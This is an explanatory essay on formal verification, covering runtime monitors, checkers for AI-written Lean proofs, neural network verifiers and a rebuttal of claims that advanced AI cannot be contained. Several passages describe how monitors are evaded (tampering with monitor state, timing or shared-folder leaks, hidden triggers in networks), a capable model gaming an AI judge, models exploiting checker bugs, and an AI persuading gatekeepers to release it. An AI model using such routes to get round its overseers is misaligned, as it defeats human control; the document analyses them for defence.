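"Never prints FIRE" is a safety property, because once a program prints the word, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually replies" is a liveness property, because a program that has been silent for a year may still reply. "Safety" has only this technical meaning here, so "never sounds the fire alarm" is also a safety property, even though enforcing it could be dangerous.

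Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Total correctness, for example, consists of partial correctness, which is a safety property, and termination, which is a liveness property. The proof about the summing loop therefore had two parts, using an invariant to prove the answer correct and the shrinking quantity n − i to prove that the loop stops.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, a run is hopeless if it reaches a point where no continuation could satisfy P. "The run is not hopeless" is a safety property. "The run satisfies P or is hopeless" is a liveness property, because at any point either some continuation satisfies P or the run is already hopeless. A run satisfies P exactly when it has both properties.

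### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

A monitor can observe the steps of a single run and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems work this way. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

Any rule that a monitor can enforce meets three conditions, which together make it a safety property. The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor has no information about later steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule even if a later step might put things right, because the program could end before that step. The monitor must also act after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable within finitely many steps.

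One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. For a secret file, the monitor needs to remember only one fact:

```
has_read := no
before each step of the program:
    if has_read = yes and the step sends a message then stop the program
    if the step reads the secret file then has_read := yes
```

The monitor can recognise the forbidden step of sending the file when the program attempts it, even if a malicious author has hidden the trigger behind a cryptographic hash that would defeat a solver. Operating systems are a convenient place for such checks because programs can open files and send messages only through the kernel. The seL4 kernel is a verified enclosure for unverified programs, since its theorem holds for any programs that run on top of it.

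No monitor of this kind can enforce "eventually replies". A reply may still come later, so the monitor can never detect a violation, and stopping the program would prevent any reply.

"Replies within five seconds" is a safety property, since nothing the program does later can undo a missed deadline. But a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce it. Stopping the program after 4.9 seconds doesn't stop the clock, so the user still has no reply at five seconds. Schneider used a deadline of this kind to show that not every safety property is enforceable. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it takes too many, though the user still gets no reply.

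*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins. It cannot enforce "every request is followed by a delivery within three time units", because a clock tick breaks that rule and the monitor cannot prevent the tick.

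To meet a deadline measured in seconds, the enclosure must be able to act in the program's place. For example, it could send "no answer available" after four seconds. This satisfies "replies within five seconds" if the specification accepts such a reply and the enclosure always runs on time. Basin and colleagues mention work by Ligatti and others on monitors that can insert and suppress actions as well as stop a program.

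Undecidability can also make a safety property unenforceable. An example is "never sends anyone a program that can print FIRE". A violation happens at a definite moment, when the program sends the message, but to recognise it the monitor would have to decide whether an arbitrary program can print FIRE. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "never sends a program without a proof that it cannot print FIRE".

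### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose a file contains one secret bit. Two programs read the file, then one prints 1 whatever the bit is, while the other prints the bit. If the bit is 1, both runs look the same to a monitor, although only the second program reveals the secret. Whether the printed 1 reveals anything depends on what the program would have printed in a different run, where the bit was 0.

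*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses the word "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a program's whole set of runs. Its main example is noninterference, a strict form of secrecy in which the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Another example is a mean response time of less than one second over all runs, which permits a very slow run if the others are fast enough. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also includes robustness, which roughly means that small changes to the input do not greatly change the output.

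A monitor can cause a leak by stopping a program. Suppose a program prints a secret bit, and the monitor stops it only when the output would be 1. An observer can then work out the bit from whether anything appears. Stopping a program cannot cause it to violate a safety property, because removing some of its runs never makes the remaining ones violate the property.

A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule that refers to single runs. For example, it can forbid a program to send messages after reading the secret file. Messages sent before the program reads the file cannot depend on its contents, and none are sent afterwards. This also blocks harmless messages, such as a request for the weather forecast. Schneider notes that the strictest rule, which allows no runs, would also prevent every leak.

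Even this rule covers only messages. A program could read the bit, then finish at once if it is 0 or run for an hour if it is 1. It would send nothing, but anyone who could see when it finished would learn the bit.

An enclosure that controls the program's inputs can also use secure multi-execution. It runs two copies of the program, giving one the real secret and the other a blank file. People who may know the secret see the first copy's output, and the public sees the second's. The public output cannot depend on the secret, because the copy that produced it never received it. Schneider's result does not apply to this method, because the enclosure does more than observe one run. However, the method takes about twice as much computation, and the copies may still affect each other's timing if they share a computer. *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs*,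 by Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, studies what enforcement can achieve in general when the program's text is unavailable.

### Checking each answer

If we care only about a program's answers, we may be able to let it run freely and check each answer before using it. Some programs make this easy by also returning a certificate, extra information that helps a checker confirm the answer. Computer scientists call algorithms that do this certifying algorithms.

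An extended version of Euclid's algorithm is an example. For 48 and 18, it returns the greatest common divisor, 6, together with the multipliers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that

48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6

Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The answer is therefore right, regardless of how the program found it.

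Suppose a hidden trigger makes the program return 3 for this pair. The checker rejects the answer whatever certificate comes with it, because 48 and 18 are multiples of 6, so no whole-number multipliers can make the sum equal 3. A careless check might accept 3, since it divides both numbers.

Solvers can produce certificates too. If a solver finds values that make a formula true, anyone can substitute them and see. If it reports that no such values exist, it can supply a list of deductions. Suppose a formula has two true-or-false variables, a and b, and four requirements:

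- a or b is true.
- a is true or b is false.
- a is false or b is true.
- a and b are not both true.

The first two requirements together force a to be true, and the last two force it to be false, so no values satisfy them all. A checker can verify each deduction without repeating the solver's search, although the list of deductions may be extremely long for a large formula. Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to properties of programs.

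Each answer needs its own check, because one correct answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. Checking also can't force the program to eventually give an acceptable answer, which is a liveness property, so the program may return nothing or only answers that fail. Some answers also have no known short certificate. For example, there is generally no quick way to confirm that a recommended chess move is the best available.

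### Proofs written by untrusted AI models

A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, with two practical exceptions: people may have to adapt a proof when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. An AI model can therefore write the proof even if nobody trusts the model.

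An extreme example is the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. The export contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the checkers.

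All of this relies on the checkers, which are much smaller than the proof but still have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding mistakes in Lean's kernel (its official checker) and in other checkers. He had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked, but the risk led him to build con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

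De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the checker con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The compiler that builds con-leche may also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would then have to affect both versions to let a false proof through.

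No checker can determine whether a formal statement expresses what people mean. The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case because mathematicians had already agreed on the statement. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a successful check also does not explain the proof.

Readers can also overestimate how much a checked theorem covers. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one such space exists. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the Lean theorem does not cover. In an earlier release of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code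 for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena that theHigherGeometer quotes. OpenAI had not claimed that this code did.

### The costs of enforcement

Monitors and checkers need a specification that a computer can apply to each step or answer. Such a specification can be written for divisors and file access, but nobody can write a checker for "does no harm".

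Stopping a program can also do damage. Schneider considers a rule that a seller who has taken a customer's payment must do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can block every other action, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing. On an aircraft, stopping the flight-control software to prevent an arithmetic error could be worse than the error. The monitor can instead switch to a simpler, verified controller, but it has to switch while that controller can still recover the aircraft, and somebody has to prove that recovery is possible at that point.

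Monitoring also takes time. Checking every machine instruction can be very slow, while checking only requests to open files or send messages adds little delay. Another method, called sandboxing, inserts checks into the program's own code before it runs, so users have to trust the tool that inserts them.

The guarantee also holds only if the program cannot tamper with the monitor. If it can change has_read back to "no", it can read the file and then send it. The rule about messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A program that cannot use the network might write the secret into a shared folder that another program later uploads, or display it on a screen, where somebody can read it and type it into an email.

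## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

An enclosure works even if nobody understands the program inside it. This is useful for neural networks, because nobody writes them line by line. Designers choose a network's size and layout, and a training procedure then repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers it calculates with, to fit a set of examples. The resulting program has no author who can explain why it works or supply an invariant.

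In other respects, a network is a very simple program made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A single pass takes a fixed number of steps, so it always stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has L bits, we can decide whether every output is acceptable by trying all 2ᴸ inputs. But even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, which gives too many inputs to try, so we need a proof that covers many inputs at once.

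### Bounding a small network

This network has one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. We can try interval analysis, as for ordinary code. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that x and −x cannot both be positive.

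We can recover this fact by splitting on the sign of x. If x is in [0, 1], the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y is in [0, 1]. If x is in [−1, 0], the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y is again in [0, 1]. The two cases give the true range, [0, 1], and prove the specification.

Sometimes better bounds make splitting unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. The best current tools carry linear bounds like these through the whole network. In larger networks the bounds loosen from layer to layer, so the tools still have to split.

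The general method is branch and bound. The tool computes bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs. If they don't prove the specification, it searches the region for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the region or fixes the sign of one ReLU's input, and repeats the process on each part. Once it has fixed every sign, the network is linear on that part, and a standard algorithm can decide exactly whether the specification holds there. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ parts.

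How easily we can prove something also depends on how the network is built. If we add a final layer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − z), where z is the original output, the network's output stays the same for x between −1 and 1, because z never exceeds 1 there. But interval analysis now gives exactly [0, 1] without any splitting. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems that generalise this, showing that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate the functions we want. However, building such a network probably takes exponentially many units.

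### The worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a specification made of linear inequalities. We can easily check a proposed violation by running the network. But no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The requirement "a or b or c" becomes

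1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. If a formula has n requirements, we can build one such unit for each and add their outputs. The total can reach n exactly when some input values satisfy every requirement, so a tool that could determine whether the output ever reaches n could also determine whether the formula can be satisfied. A few extra ReLUs prevent the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5.

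A network can therefore contain a trigger that is as hard to find as the solution to a difficult puzzle. The undetectable triggers of Goldwasser and her colleagues also rely on hard problems.

Ordinary trained networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues observed that after their tool had fixed the input signs for about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the rest.

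### The ACAS Xu networks

They tested the tool on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. To save memory, engineers wanted to replace the table with 45 networks, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance between the two aircraft and the speed of each.

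An earlier certification method had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 2 in a million by the rule of three. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties that cover whole regions of inputs. Two of these require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The tool proved both properties for all 42 networks they were tested on.

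Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved this property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about four and a half days of computing in total. The tool also found an input on which one network gave different advice from the original table, and the engineers planned to correct this mistake by retraining.

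None of these theorems proves that the aircraft won't collide. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move when they follow the advice. The tool's developers also acknowledged that they could not guarantee its soundness, because it used rounded arithmetic.

### The 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. In the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers, three tools settled all 186 questions about them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 regular sets of questions, compared with 16 regular sets the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

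The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the sets, where "parameters" means weights and constants.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a controlled system safe | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
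| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Classify images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classify images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Classify large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every property of the largest network, though some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled just 62% of the questions about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, even though the transformers were less than a thousandth of the size. Transformers multiply calculated values by each other, which makes linear bounds much less precise. The transformer questions were also harder because the organisers had removed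 those that a simple method could prove.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This is weak evidence that ACT is better, because the organisers had also removed the images for which they could find a violation. A tool that always answered "proved" might have scored just as well. On other sets, ACT gave ten answers that the judges counted as incorrect.

A separate set tests for such mistakes with violations that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and the judges penalised one of its answers. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, found 39 and gave no incorrect answers in the whole regular competition, although its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

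Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. If an output is very close to the limit, the proof may not hold for the network that actually runs.

According to Ladner and colleagues, a long-term goal of the competition is to require verifiers to supply checkable proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a way to shorten such proofs. The verifier proves the property for a simplified network, then proves that the simplified network's possible outputs include all those of the original.

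Language models are far larger than the networks in the competition. *BEAVER* (2025) describes experiments on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The largest is about 500 times the size of VGG16 and nearly a million times the size of the small transformers. The most capable current models are probably even larger.

*BEAVER* notes that sound verification of language models is generally considered infeasible at their scale, and offers a more limited guarantee. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For a given prompt, the method explores the most likely continuations and adds up their probabilities. Suppose it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 90% and unacceptable ones with 4%. The remaining 6% could be either, so the probability of an unacceptable answer is between 4% and 10%. This bound is sound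 and narrows as the method explores more continuations, but it applies only to that prompt.

### Why most proved properties are local

Most of the image questions are about local robustness, meaning that the network's label for one particular image stays the same when each value in the image changes by at most a small amount. For a 32-by-32 colour image whose 3,072 values can each go up or down by one step, a single proof covers up to 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images. However, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, and the proof covers only those close to the original.

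Researchers choose such properties because they can state them formally. Almost imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat shouldn't turn it into a photograph of a dog, so the network should give the altered versions the same label as the original. To state formally that the network recognises every cat, we would need a formula that picks out all images of cats, and that formula could largely replace the network.

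We also cannot require local robustness around every image. We can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog through many tiny steps. If the network labels the first "cat" and the last "dog", the label must change at some step, and the network is not robust there. Katz and colleagues therefore defined a global version using the network's numerical scores. When the input changes slightly, the scores must also change only slightly. A tool can check this by comparing two copies of the network, but it must then handle twice as many ReLUs and consider the whole range of inputs. Katz and colleagues proved the property only for small networks.

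Training can make local proofs easier, but it tends to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained for verification that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 84% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove it both correct and robust to changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 on 66%. A similar network classified 57% correctly and was provably robust to changes of up to 8 steps on 35%.

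The sentence classifiers show how hard it is to define a small change to a sentence. One of them detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns the sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. A proof holds for every point in the box, but another rewording may fall outside it, and a violation inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

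Global properties are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities with known meanings. "The other aircraft is directly ahead" is a simple condition on distances and angles, but no similar condition on pixels defines "a cat".

### Proofs that use a network's internals

General-purpose verifiers work without information about the method a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether that information can shorten proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights how it produces its answers.

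Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. A transformer gives each part of its input a share of "attention" and combines the parts in proportion to their shares. These networks had learned to give larger numbers more attention and to copy whichever number received the most. Each number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, so if the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets slightly more than half of the attention.

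Each network has only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could find its exact accuracy by trying them all. They compared this exhaustive check with proofs that used what they had learned about the network.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
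| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second method relies on a theorem that this type of network is right on the full input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one of the others. The third method goes further by finding the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately. These worst cases may never occur together, so the bound is lower than the true accuracy, just as intervals gave [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. Without one of the researchers' tricks for combining the parts, the bound fell to 35%.

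Bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, but the weights contained small irregularities that the explanation did not cover. These had little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When the researchers simplified four of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. In a large network, errors have many more layers in which to combine. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why these errors don't grow. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, but these would not be proofs.

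A bound on accuracy is also a weak guarantee against triggers. An accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker could choose which ones.

Later work applied the method to other small mathematical tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a part of the network that earlier studies of the same task had left unexplained, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtains bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of its networks. It also shows that its explanation is better than earlier ones, because the explanation leads to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to identify the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with guarantees that cover whole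 regions of inputs. It notes that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Networks in open-ended loops

Everything so far concerns a single pass. A language model produces one token per pass, adds it to the text and runs again until it produces a token that marks the end. Melo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees it ever will, so developers impose a limit on the number of passes. An AI agent adds an outer loop, in which the model can use tools and store information:

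```
Agent(task):
    write the task to memory
    repeat
        action := N(the part of memory now in view)
        carry out the action
    until the action is "finish"
```

Even if N is tiny, this loop can be as hard to analyse as any program. Nobody knows whether Antihydra, the six-state Turing machine, ever halts. It has twelve rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. A network can store them with twelve ReLUs, each of which outputs 1 for its own combination and 0 for the others. Suppose N is this network, and its actions are to write a symbol, move along the memory and record the new state. We can prove that N always returns the right rule by checking all twelve inputs. But if the memory is unlimited, nobody knows whether the agent will ever finish.

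N could also store the rules of a universal Turing machine. The task can then be an arbitrary program, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide for every task whether the agent will ever print FIRE. The same problem arises more directly for an agent that can write and run code. If the agent's memory is limited, the question is decidable, but only in principle.

A specification for a single pass through the network may also miss violations that take several passes, such as reading a secret file and then sending a message. Melo and colleagues note that a judge evaluating a single output gives no guarantee about the whole loop.

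Researchers can still prove that some loops containing a network are safe. In the competition's questions about controlled systems, one network repeatedly chooses an action, and a second network marks out a set of states. The verifier has to show that every state in the set meets the safety requirement and that the next state is always in the set too. The set is then an invariant, so a system that starts in it stays safe.

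These systems have between two and six state variables, and the proofs assume known equations for how the state changes. An agent that browses the web has no such equations. Its state includes all the text it has stored, and any web page it opens can add more.

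## Do these limits show that advanced AI cannot be proved safe?

An AI agent that can write and run code can, in principle, run any program. Some researchers have inferred from this that nobody could prove a highly capable AI system safe, however carefully it was built.

### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) made an argument of this kind that received wide press coverage. It describes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output.

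To contain R, they ask for two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether running R on D will harm humans. Control(R, D) prevents the run if it will and allows it if it will not. They assume that somebody has defined "harm humans" precisely, and prove that even then no program can compute Harm for every R and D. Their proof uses this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run the Turing machine T on input I
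    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans is an explicit action that harms people and takes finite time. Running T cannot harm anyone, because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape. HaltHarm is therefore the earlier program Alarm with HarmHumans in place of FIRE, so a program that computed Harm would decide the halting problem.

To apply the argument about arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any Turing machine, that D can contain any program, and that R's language includes HarmHumans. R may then find HaltHarm in its input and run it, so no procedure can predict for every D whether R will do harm. They conclude that containment is impossible.

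This conclusion follows only if R carries out a harmful action whenever a program it is running calls for one. R's ability to run any program is not enough. The proof itself relies on T being harmless to run, since T has no access to the world. An AI system could run all the programs it writes under the same conditions, inside an enclosure that lets out only certain outputs. For example, Enclosure(p, n) can run any program p, and a short proof shows that it never prints FIRE.

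Control also has to be exact, preventing every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice we would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But a sound controller that blocks every run it cannot prove harmless never lets a harmful one through. Its only mistakes are to block harmless runs, and the theorem does not estimate how many useful runs it would block. In the extreme case, people could isolate the AI completely and get no benefit from it. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this option and warn that even a narrow question-and-answer channel would let the AI manipulate its users, which is a serious security concern but is unrelated to the halting problem.

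### Particular programs and general learners

A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

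*design implement and verify*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies the impossibility argument to addition. Its example program returns *a* + *b* unless some Turing machine *T* stops within *a* steps, in which case it returns *a* + *b* − 1. The program adds correctly if and only if *T* never stops, so no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program adds two numbers. Some adding programs can still be proved correct, so this kind of argument does not rule out proving an AI system safe.

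Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence could not belong to such a class, because its designers would write it in a general-purpose language, give it powerful sensors and let it take the state of the world as its input. They think a more limited machine could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

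It is difficult to prove things about a system that can learn almost anything, because its later behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its designers do not know in advance. Any proof about it has to hold whatever it learns. Using a general-purpose language does not prevent a proof, since seL4's programmers used C. An unlimited range of inputs does not prevent one either, since seL4's theorem holds whatever programs run on the kernel.

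An AI's generality limits which properties we can prove, but we can still prove some important ones. For example, if a monitor blocks all messages after an AI has read a secret file, the AI will not send the file, whatever it has learned. But whether an AI gives good medical advice depends on whether it has learned medicine correctly, which we cannot prove from the design of its learning procedure alone.

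CSER also suggests that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, just as a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program but has reasons for choosing particular ones. This reply is less convincing, because knowing that a system has reasons for choosing its programs does not tell us what those programs will do, and a ban on running new code would make many AI agents much less useful. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That effort may be very small, since the Collatz loop has only three lines and nobody knows whether it always stops.

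### Properties of how a machine computes

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Alfonseca and colleagues stated Rice's theorem too broadly. The theorem covers only non-trivial properties of a Turing machine's behaviour, so it does not apply to a property such as having exactly ten states. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and concluded that we might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived.

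Fox argues that many properties people want in an AI are not purely behavioural. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, we would probably have thought it less intelligent, even with the same answers. He also proposes a stricter definition of containment, under which a machine must not reveal dangerous information in its output or while it is computing. Suppose a machine writes a secret on its tape, erases it and then gives a harmless answer. It computes the same function as a machine that never wrote the secret, but anyone who could see the tape could have read the secret. Containment in this sense is not behavioural, so Fox concludes that it may be decidable after all.

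He is right that Rice's theorem does not apply, but the method behind it still works. A program that runs M on x without writing the secret anywhere, and then prints the secret, leaks exactly when M stops on x. So no procedure can decide for every machine whether it is contained in Fox's sense. A time limit does not change this if it allows programs like Delayed, which runs M for only n steps on input n.

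Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable, but for a different reason. He cites five experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade a human "gatekeeper" over chat to let him out, succeeding three times. These results are evidence about how well people resist persuasion, which has no bearing on whether containment is undecidable.

Fox also argues that an AI is a physical device and so, as far as we know, cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. If so, no AI can decide the halting problem, however clever it is. It may still find proofs about particular programs that people would never have found.

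### Forced halting and filtered outputs

Melo and colleagues proved that no verifier can judge every AI system, but they do not conclude that safe AI is impossible. They recommend starting with components that have proofs and combining them only in ways that preserve the property we want. For example, each layer of a neural network takes a fixed time, so any finite stack of layers also stops in a fixed time.

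Stopping is unusually easy to preserve in this way. Components that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, if one only lists chemicals and another only gives quantities, the two might together produce a recipe for a poison. To use the method for "does no harm", we would need a general rule for which combinations of harmless components are harmless, and nobody has one.

For agents that run in a loop, Melo and colleagues propose a built-in counter or parameter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest limiting the system to about 32 final states so that human specialists could examine each one. They claim that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable too. The title of their version in *Scientific Reports* makes a similar claim.

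The program Delayed is a counterexample to the general claim. It always stops, but no procedure can decide for every such program whether it ever prints FIRE. To make the question decidable, we also have to limit the size of the input, as Melo and colleagues do in their example of a network with L input bits. Even then, the check may be impractical. A single run of 2⁸⁰ steps, which they describe as a tractable limit, would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

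Their other proposal is much easier to use, because it checks each output instead of verifying the model:

```
Filtered(x):
    y := Model(x)
    if Judge(x, y) = "acceptable" then
        return y
    else
        return a default output that the judge accepts
```

If the model and the judge always stop, Filtered returns only outputs that the judge accepts. As with Enclosure, this holds however the model works. Forced halting is useful because the judge needs a finished output to examine.

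The filter avoids undecidability, but it guarantees only what the judge can check. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. Since a probability must lie between 0 and 1, a filter can replace any number outside that range. The output is then always a valid probability, but it may still be 99% for a picture of a dog. To detect this error, the judge would have to recognise cats itself.

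Nobody knows how to write a judge for "does no harm", and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty. Developers could train a second AI model as the judge, but the theorem would guarantee only that the second model had approved each output. If the first model is very capable and optimizes for approval, it may produce harmful outputs that the second model accepts.

### Changing hardware

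In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a guarantee for one finite machine is not enough, because an AI may later run on different hardware. He accepts that exhaustive search can in principle verify any fixed, finite system. But he argues, based on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, that no algorithm can certify safety for all finite hardware.

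Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no procedure can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. First-order statements can be about all the objects in a structure, but not about all sets of those objects.

To prove it, we take any Turing machine M and write a statement describing a run of M that ends with M halting. The objects are the moments of the run and the cells of the tape, and the relations record which symbol is in each cell at each moment. If M halts, its finite run gives a finite structure in which the statement is true. If M never halts, no such structure exists, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure. A procedure that listed every statement true in all finite structures would therefore confirm, for every M that runs forever, that it does so,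 which no procedure can do.

This limit applies to a procedure that must handle every statement, and so every program. It does not prevent us from proving that a particular program is safe on hardware of every size. For example, the short proof about the program that counts 1s works for numbers of any length.

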